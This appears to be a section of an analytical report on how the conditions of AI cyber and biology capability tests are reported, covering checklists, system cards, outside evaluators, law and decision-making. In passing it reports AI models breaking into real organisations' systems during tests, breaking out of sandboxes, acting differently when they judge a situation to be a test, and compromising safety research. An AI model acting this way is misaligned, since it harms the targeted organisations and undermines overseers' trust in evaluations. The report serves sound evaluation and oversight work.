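Coverage can also change a condition instead of dropping it. EconoTimes' headline, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), turned 12 runs of one test into 12 tests. A reader could easily conclude that the model had beaten 12 different networks, which would be much stronger evidence that its skills carry over to new targets. The line beneath it did mention the infrastructure problem that stopped GPT-6 Astra's last run, which the other three headlines and their descriptions omitted.

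Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) did better than any of them in its opening paragraph. It answers the headline with "Yes, in a test setting", then lists the 12 successful runs, the lack of human help, the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the setup error. It adds that the result doesn't show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. But its only time and cost figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, are from the fastest run.

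## Reporting standards and what system cards contain

AISI decided for itself how much to publish about Zero Energy, and most developers have had similar freedom with their own tests, so their reports vary a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies. It listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations that Anthropic reported in detail for Claude 4 Opus, and none for DeepSeek's R1.

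A reporting standard gives developers a list of details to publish, and it helps readers notice which ones are missing.

### STREAM

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

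| Category | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question with a response |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the designers wrote and checked the grading criteria, and who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques used to get the model's best performance |
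| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the test, or another comparison if a human one isn't suitable |
| Interpretation | The conclusions and the evidence for them, what would prove them wrong, predictions, disagreements, and the time allowed for interpreting results before release |

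The criteria on elicitation matter most for conditional results. A developer has to name the exact version it tested, list the safety measures that were active, and explain any changes it made to its methods because of them. It also has to describe the elicitation "in sufficient detail", including the tools and scaffold. Without these facts, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model, a poor setup, or active safeguards.

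Each criterion has a minimum standard and a full-credit standard. A report partly satisfies the criterion if it includes everything in the minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the full-credit details. Suppose a criterion's minimum were the number of runs and an error range, and full credit also required an explanation of how the evaluator calculated the range. A report that included the explanation but omitted the number of runs would get no credit.

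STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could score well by fully describing a test whose questions are answered in any textbook, or score badly by saying little about an excellent test. A high score therefore means that outsiders have enough information to judge the test for themselves.

Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks. It leaves out red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. It also leaves out uplift studies, although an appendix gives preliminary guidance on them. McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. Many of the criteria would apply unchanged, such as the model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs.

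A cyber range also has conditions that a set of biology questions lacks. The checklist has no criterion for where the model started in the network, whether anyone defended the network, or where failed runs stopped. A report on Zero Energy could probably have met every criterion without mentioning the router fault. A cyber version of the checklist would need something like the condition table for Zero Energy, with a row for each feature of the environment.

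### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one evaluation. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19.

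The three companies left out different information. All used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, but none reported both an error range and a human score for it.

| Detail | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
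| An example question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would disprove the conclusions | No | No | No |

The companies could at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria by copying one another's best practice. None of the three reports met the other seven for any benchmark. The lack of elicitation details is probably the most serious of these gaps, because a different scaffold or token budget can change a score by ten points or more.

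Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can change a conclusion. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which models must find every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this recommendation because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report. OpenAI also used an early version of the question set. But if the report had noted that its format was easier than the alternatives, readers would have known that both models might have reached the test's ceiling.

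The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. For a reader worried about weapons, this is much more informative than an improvement on the previous Gemini. The virology comparison favors Gemini, however, because the experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the easier one.

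Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and published no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary. This would add very little of the test to future models' training data.

The comparison has limits. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so their study does not independently test whether the criteria are the right ones. Deciding whether a report met a criterion took judgement, although two analysts usually assessed each evaluation separately and the companies had a chance to object. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry average was probably worse.

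### Broader proposals

Other researchers have proposed reporting formats that are not specific to weapons. McCaslin and colleagues list several. "Model cards", first proposed in 2019, describe a model and its test results in a standard form. A "Foundation Model Transparency Report" would add the prompting methods, training strategies and code behind the results. "Audit Cards" cover the circumstances of an evaluation, including how much computing power and data the evaluators had and who reviewed their work.

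These formats make it easier to find a condition, but they don't show how it affects the score. Jo and Wilson argue that every score rests on assumptions about ability, which suggests adding a sentence to any card on why success on the test should indicate success at the real activity. For a benchmark of known software flaws, the sentence might be "we assume that a model that can exploit these flaws can exploit new ones of similar difficulty". Readers could then dispute or test the assumption, which they can't do if they are given only a percentage.

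The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar step before testing begins, in which companies write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. Every member firm has a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), but thresholds remain difficult to set and evaluate. If a developer published the scenario next to the test result, readers could check whether the test conditions matched it.

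### What recent system cards state

A long system card can still leave outsiders unable to check its main results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depended on the company's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, configurations unavailable to the public or large computing budgets. Similar practices were common at the other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google on comparisons between models and on contamination, though it had stopped disclosing some contamination details.

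Recent cards and announcements mention many of the conditions that affect a result, often in a few words. The statements in the next table come from several of them, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The last column lists what else a reader would need.

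| Condition | Statement | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model | Which of the two produced each result |
| Scaffold | xAI tested Grok 4.20 as a single agent unless it says otherwise | Results for the multi-agent mode |
| Token budget | Some Mythos 5 results needed large computing budgets, according to Simula | The budget for each test, and whether the score was still rising |
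| Attempts | OpenAI has used pass@12 for its hardest capture-the-flag tasks | The average over single attempts |
| Supplied access | GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", according to OpenAI | Which tools, and access to what |
| Defences | Astra can exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems" | Which protections, and whether anyone responded to alerts |
| Chain completion | Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to its tests for Claude Opus 5 | How many runs finished, and where the others stopped |
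| Safeguards | Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled, according to Pogorelec | Which safeguards, and the result with them on |

xAI's statement is short, but it tells readers something important. Customers can use Grok 4.20 as a team of agents, and most of the results in the card come from one agent working alone. If a team does better, those results understate what a customer could do with the product.

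OpenAI's phrase "the right tools and access" is vaguer. It could mean an ordinary internet connection and free software, which almost any attacker has, or the source code and an account on the target system, which very few have.

Readers need to know the test conditions to interpret Anthropic's result for Mythos 5.2. The company tested the model on CVE Rediscovery, a set of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 ran with its safeguards disabled, which made the comparison fairer because blocked requests might otherwise have caused some of the gap.

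The gap is 8.3 percentage points, or about 152 vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports it as a relative increase of 10.2%, but it would be equally correct to say that Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer of them.

The model may also have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training, so readers need to know how many became public before its training data ended. Newly found flaws avoid most of that problem. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 in searches of Firefox. But he was comparing separate searches, and the benchmark comparison used a different older model, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

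### When another model answers

Fable 5.2's safeguards can make it unclear which model an evaluator has tested. When Fable blocks a request, another model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A test of Fable with its safeguards on could therefore combine the results of two or three models under one name.

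Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 100 cyber tasks. Fable answers 40 and solves 30 of them. The other 60 are blocked and go to Opus 4.8, which solves 12. The product's success rate is 42%, which is useful to someone worried about what a subscriber can do. But Fable solves 75% of the tasks it answers, and Opus 4.8 solves 20%. A report should count the blocked requests and give each model's results separately.

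Anthropic also changed the safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks can't show whether that is true, because it could mean that Fable stopped blocking harmless requests or that it started missing harmful ones. To find out, an evaluator would have to send both versions the same harmful requests and compare the answers.

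Some safeguards are harder for an outsider to detect. Simula reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with a background measure that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outside evaluator using the public product might record the lower score as the model's real ability.

### Conditions reported far from the result

Mowshowitz quotes two further details of the Mythos 5.2 biology exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the teams had significant problems with the software around the model, and Anthropic says the model wasn't necessarily to blame.

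The faulty software may have made the model look less helpful than it was. The 15 working days are an estimate by graders, not a measured time, so they could be too high or too low. A summary that gave only the 15 days would leave out both points.

Mowshowitz, who had asked what score would have counted as reaching CB-2, thinks such decisions still depend largely on overall judgement. He doubts the method would give advance warning of a model that crossed the threshold. STREAM's criterion on results that would disprove a conclusion addresses this problem, because a developer that names the decisive result before the test can't change the standard after seeing the score.

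A card can also state how common a problem is without stating its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to the Mythos 5.2 card. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, investigators found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

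These tests measured the model's conduct, so the 43% doesn't carry over directly to its hacking or biology scores. The objection still applies to those scores, because readers can't correct for an effect without knowing its direction.

Where a result appears in a system card also affects who sees it. Simula found that the Mythos 5 card reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". One was AISI's finding that the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. People who relied on the card's summary could easily miss that result.

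### Keeping a card correct

Developers sometimes discover late that a stated condition was wrong, as Anthropic did when it found that a configuration error had connected some of its tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during those tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access. One of those runs, from January, contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

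For about seven months, Anthropic could have sincerely described the January test as offline. A dated list of corrections would help readers who had already used such a result.

OpenAI (2026) keeps a list of changes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September 2026, for example, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added the new results in an appendix. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Dots change the scaffold around Astra and how long it can work, so results from before their release may understate what the model can do inside them.

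According to its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, so a condition missing from a model card may appear in the longer report. Google has also published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, the latest in April 2026. Anyone reporting that a model is below a threshold should therefore name the version of the framework.

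Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines cyber risk as how far the model, "if integrated into an AI system", could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. Under that definition, a claim about cyber risk covers both the model and the system around it. A test would have to use a scaffold about as good as one an attacker might build to support such a claim.

### How METR describes its own limits

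Readers also need to know how much an outside evaluator could see and whether the developer controlled what the evaluator published. METR now puts this information at the top of many of its reports. Its reports on Anthropic's models mostly concern automated AI research, but the same disclosures would suit a cyber or biological evaluation.

The Mythos 5.2 card includes a summary of tests that METR ran before release. On its own site, METR (2026) says that it received no payment and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final wording. It tested an early snapshot of the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses, and Anthropic supplied some further information. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

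METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was one AI research task and information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher, so the conclusion depends partly on Anthropic's own account. It also concerns a version that customers may never have used.

METR's terms have varied a lot, even within one autumn. The next table also includes its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September (METR, 2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

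| Document | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 summary, September | Ten business days of API access, with five tasks, and other information | Could review and edit it |
| Risk Report review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report and nothing else | Could redact it or stop publication, but removed nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Much more internal information | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
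| Mythos 5.2 summary, November | API access to an early snapshot and some information | Could review and edit it |

METR had the most access in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but readers saw only part of the evidence that persuaded it. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the hidden evidence exists and how much weight METR gave it, though they can't check it.

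Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. This is less reassuring about reviews in general than about this one, because readers would never see a review that a company had stopped. An evaluator that publishes regularly could help by listing how many reviews it had completed and how many of them were published.

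METR also states that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Without that statement, a reader could take "tested by METR" as confirmation that the model was below those thresholds.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR needed other evidence to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A developer needs an upper bound to show that a model is below a threshold, so an evaluator that fails to find one should say so prominently, as METR did.

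### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific rules on test methods. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires evaluators to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers realistically could, for example by adjusting the model's computing budget, scaffold and tools. It also calls for evaluations that are reproducible and valid outside the test.

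Most of the resulting detail goes to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. An official could therefore know the token budget behind a score when a hospital or bank does not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not explicitly require developers to publish the scaffold, the token budget or the number of attempts, and it's unclear whether leaving one out could make a statement misleading.

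SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that built an equally capable model with fewer operations would not have to publish these summaries for it, even if testing found dangerous capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

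A developer could comply fully with California's law and still publish a result that readers can't interpret. STREAM has stricter standards for reporting test conditions, but it is voluntary.

### Details that could help an attacker

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, because a full account of a biological test could teach someone which questions to ask, and published prompts could show them how to ask. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. Reed and colleagues gave credit for a withheld detail when a report included such a statement.

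The Frontier Model Forum's proposal on biological tests sorts details into three tiers, from those that developers can generally publish to those that very few people should see. The same approach could work for other dangerous-capability tests. Developers could, for example, sort the details by how much each would help an attacker.

| Detail | Value to an attacker | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
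| Model version, token budget, number of runs | Very little | Everyone |
| Which defences were missing from a test network | Very little, since the network isn't real | Everyone |
| Scaffold | Some, if the evaluator built it for attacks | Everyone in outline, trusted evaluators in full |
| Prompts that got past the safeguards | High while they still work | The developer and trusted evaluators |
| A newly discovered flaw in real software | High until users install the fix | The software's maker, then everyone |
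| Detailed answers about making a weapon | High, with no date at which they become safe | A few specialists with a need to check the grading |

The first two rows contain the conditions that most often change how a reader should interpret a result. Secrecy about dangerous material is therefore a poor reason to omit a token budget or the absence of a security team.

Redactions made for commercial reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster progress by competitors could create risks, so that reason may be sincere. But keeping the information secret also benefits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell which consideration mattered more. They could at least see from METR's table which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

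A third party's statement needs conditions of its own. If it says only that an institute "reviewed the evaluation", readers don't know whether the institute repeated the test or skimmed a summary. In an invented example, a more useful statement might read:

> The developer gave us all 40 questions, the prompts and the full transcripts. We regraded ten answers and agreed with the original grade on nine. The questions cover planning but no laboratory work. We did not run the model ourselves. The developer was allowed to remove confidential details from this statement but removed none.

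## How decision-makers use and misuse conditional results

A reader who knows every condition of a test still can't decide what to do about the result from the test alone. They also need to estimate how many real targets resemble the one in the test and how much each attempt would cost an attacker.

### From a success rate to expected harm

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts against a test network with no security team. An attacker has a list of 1,000 companies, and 5% of them have networks like the one in the test. Assume for now that the model always fails against the others. The attacker's average chance of success per company is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, but an attacker who tries all 1,000 will break into about 40.

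If attacked, 50 of these companies have an 80% chance of a break-in and the other 950 have none, so the 4% average doesn't describe any of them. A board needs to know which group its company is in, and the average doesn't show that.

The average can even fall while the harm grows.

| Possible targets | Share matching the test | Average chance of success | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 16% | 16 |
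| 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 80 |

Whether anyone would make 1,000 attempts depends on the cost. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the attempts would cost $168,000, or $4,200 per break-in. If the attacker could identify the 50 vulnerable companies with a check costing $1 per company, the cost would fall to $235 per break-in. Without that check, a human team that charged $20,000 per attempt and had the same success rate would cost $500,000 per break-in, so hiring one would make sense only against very valuable targets.

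Cheaper hacking attempts put smaller organisations at risk, even if the model is no more skilled than the people it replaces. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA makes a similar argument about Anthropic's Mythos models. He argues that criminals with limited resources have preferred targets that are easy to hack and pay well, such as healthcare, and that lower costs make more targets worth attacking.

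The total also depends on the assumption about the other 950 companies. If the model succeeded against just 10% of them, that would add 95 break-ins, more than twice as many as in the group that matched the test. Nobody has measured the actual rate, because the test didn't include networks like theirs.

### Acting before anyone has measured the gap

A company doesn't always need to know how far a test result carries over to its own network. If a protective measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth buying when the probability p of that loss satisfies:

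> p > C / L

Suppose a measure costs £50,000 and would prevent a £2 million loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2.5%. If the company's experts disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 40%, the company can buy the measure without settling the disagreement, because both figures are above 2.5%.

A measure costing £400,000 has a break-even point of 20%, which falls between the experts' estimates. A better test could therefore change the decision, so it may be worth paying for one or waiting for the next published result. The break-even point also rises if the measure is less effective, and doubles if it prevents only half of such losses.

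Acting early is easiest to justify when the measure is cheap, useful against other threats and easy to reverse. Removing an unused system from the internet meets all three conditions. Cutting off remote access for every doctor in a hospital could harm patients, so the board would need much stronger evidence.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people were still arguing in June about how dangerous it was. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defended the alarm but took back one of his own claims. In a video made a few days after the announcement, he had described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

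He thought there was about an even chance that people had overstated the model's abilities, but argued that a strong response was right either way. In his view, what a model can do matters much more for society than its lead over other models. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, he found that more worrying, because it meant these abilities were spreading faster. He also pointed to Firefox, whose security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and credited the increase to both the model and the software around it.

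Wiblin didn't find the lack of visible disasters very reassuring. Safeguards might have been working, intruders might have stayed hidden, or criminals might have been slow to change their methods.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how the model found the vulnerabilities or how much people had helped: "To me, the conditions and the scenarios are what matter."

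Lewis was sceptical for a different reason. He thought the leading cyber powers had probably had similar abilities for years, and that the best criminal groups already succeeded so often that Mythos would mostly save them money. He expected countries and criminals that lack resources to gain the most, and predicted a surge in cybercrime that would be expensive but not an existential threat.

Early users also reported that the models needed skilled people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes what several companies found in May. At Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the flaws the models reported were false alarms, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems. XBOW, a security testing company, found Mythos extremely powerful for reviewing source code but weaker at confirming that an attack would work. Lee Klarich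 of Palo Alto Networks warned that this would slow attackers less than defenders, because attackers already know how attacks work.

### What Epoch AI's index settled

In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). It compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025, using an index called the Cyber-ECI that puts the models on one scale.

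On that trend, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026. A company planning its defences has therefore lost probably about seven months of preparation time, but possibly as few as three or as many as thirteen.

The estimate provides little evidence about the model's ability to find new flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which models still had room to improve, and extra spending made the counts of real vulnerabilities hard to interpret. It concluded that the gain in discovery was unclear, and that the model's main advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

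That conclusion is compatible with the 30% false alarm rate at Palo Alto Networks if older models did worse on the same code. Testing older models on that code would show whether this is true.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked alike partly because of the mix-up between the two Mythos checkpoints. Some comparisons also used saturated benchmarks, on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the scores couldn't show whether one model was much better.

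Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in the index came from tests that leave more room for higher scores, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges. But the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is less certain than Epoch AI implies when it concludes that Mythos Preview is "much better than GPT-5.5".

### Which disagreements were about conditions

In several of these arguments, both sides could have been right because they were describing different situations.

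| One claim | A claim that seemed to contradict it | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 | They were about equal | The checkpoint, and whether the benchmark was saturated |
| It could break into almost any computer | AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems | The target's defences, and the help the model received |
| It could carry out attacks alone | It worked best with experts | Whether success was obvious or a person had to check the findings |
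| It made cyberattacks much more dangerous | It changed little | Whether the attacker was a poorly equipped criminal or a leading cyber power |

Wiblin's "almost any computer" shows how a writer can assume conditions but leave them out of the published sentence. He had assumed that the model would have time, computing power and some help from Anthropic. He had also meant to exclude networks with no outside connection and the most closely monitored ones. Stating these conditions would have brought the claim closer to AISI's, but wouldn't have fully corrected it. Wiblin later recognised that a model might find serious flaws in a system and still be unable to link enough of them to break in.

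Other disagreements were real, because nobody had shown how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a fixed budget, or how quickly attackers would adopt similar models. The second question was still open in the autumn. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries. But by August, Google's monthly count of previously unknown flaws that attackers were using had nearly tripled from its 2025 average, so the answer depends partly on what people count.

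The two sides also disagreed less about policy than their tone suggested. Marcus thought people were exaggerating the danger, but he still wanted governments to oversee which models companies could release, because outsiders couldn't tell real warnings from marketing.

### Objections to stating conditions

Caveats can give readers an excuse to ignore a real danger. Zorz lists seven limits on the Zero Energy result, most of which suggest a real attack would be harder, and mentions only afterwards that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results. A busy reader could stop before that point and conclude the test proved very little.

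A writer can reduce this risk by saying whom each caveat should reassure. "No security team responded" should reassure a bank whose staff watch its network day and night, but worry a school with nobody watching. The writer could add, "so the result applies most directly to organisations without a security team". Readers may also dismiss a result when the caveats are left out. Marcus's friend thought the Mythos announcement seemed "overhyped" partly because the conditions were missing.

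Another problem with long lists is that few people read them. The obvious remedy is to summarize only the conditions that could change a decision, but those differ from one reader to the next. A school with no security staff would probably do the same things whether or not the test network had cloud services, so its summary can omit that condition. A company that runs entirely on cloud services might need that condition listed first.

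A newspaper can report the one or two conditions that matter to most schools and banks, since it can't write a separate article for each.

### When conditions expire

Even an accurate caveat can become misleading as newer models are released. In April, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By December, two newer models had solved Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security. A company that had read "cannot say for sure" as "can't" and planned its 2027 budget on that basis would have had to redo the budget less than eight months later.

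The December result removed only part of the doubt. Zero Energy had some of the defensive tools that AISI's earlier ranges lacked, but there was still nobody responding to attacks. AISI also tested different models, so the result doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could have solved the range.

Benchmarks also become outdated. In June, Epoch AI could still use ExploitBench to tell the strongest models apart. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A company that saw only the 100% score might think the model could exploit anything, and it would not learn from the 39.0% score alone that the older test had become too easy.

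A result can go out of date without a new model release. Axios quotes AISI's warning from May that "capability jumps do not always require new model releases", because more computing power can also improve results. A plan to retest only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a change.

Limits on access are also temporary. AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the leading closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from its 2025 estimate of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The safeguards on downloadable models are easy to bypass, so "safeguards off" may soon describe ordinary use of models this capable. AISI cautioned that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

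### Safeguards when a developer can't rule out a threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows a developer acting before it has a firm answer. On 7 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company announced it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It had rated earlier models High, one level lower.

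Without waiting for more tests, OpenAI tightened protection of Astra's weights, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

Acting before a danger is confirmed makes sense when missing it would do far more harm than a false alarm. Monitoring a model is fairly cheap, so even a small chance that the model has reached the danger threshold can justify it. Withholding the model from everyone for a year would require a higher probability, partly because defenders would lose access too.

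But developers can say "cannot rule out" on the basis of very different evidence. One developer might test for two days, see its model fail most of the tasks, and worry that better elicitation would change the result. Another might test for two months and see its model solve every task. Both could truthfully announce that they can't rule out that their model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's announcement gave no scores, token budgets or numbers of runs, so outsiders couldn't tell which case Astra was closer to.

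Later evidence supports the August decision. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models. If OpenAI had waited for AISI's results, the stronger controls would have come almost four months later.

Saying that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability will become less useful as models solve more of the available tests. A test that every new model passes can't rule out anything, so a developer that relied on it would have to treat all its models alike. Before testing begins, the developer could publish the result that would let it rule out that a model has reached the capability threshold. If no result on the existing tests could do that, the developer needs a harder test.

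OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards although the model had reached the threshold. The decision to keep it available therefore depends on those safeguards. The test most likely to change that decision would have skilled people try to carry out a whole attack through the public product.

### Did the NCSC's December advice match the evidence?

On 1 December, the NCSC published its response to Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies, it asked organisations to first reduce what they connect to the internet and install updates for the rest "within hours (rather than days)". They should then remove old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and finally strengthen everything else, for example with better login security and tested backups.

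Zero Energy gives little direct support for putting internet-facing systems first, because the router fault let the models skip the range's outer computers. The result is better evidence for the third priority, because it shows what a model can do once it is inside a network.

Other evidence does support the NCSC's order. Models had become much better at turning known flaws into working attacks, and the automated attack system that Google described in November worked from newly released software updates. A company that takes two weeks to install an update can be attacked this way during that time.

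Most of the advice would be worth following even if the test result didn't carry over. The NCSC says its advice isn't new. In May, its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) had told organisations to prepare for a wave of software updates. In June, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommended effective security controls as the best defence against newly discovered flaws.

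Of the requests, updating within hours risks the most disruption, because a faulty update can stop a system that a hospital or factory needs. The NCSC asks for it only on systems connected to the internet, where delay is most dangerous. An organisation that can't test an update that quickly may be able to disconnect the system until testing is done.

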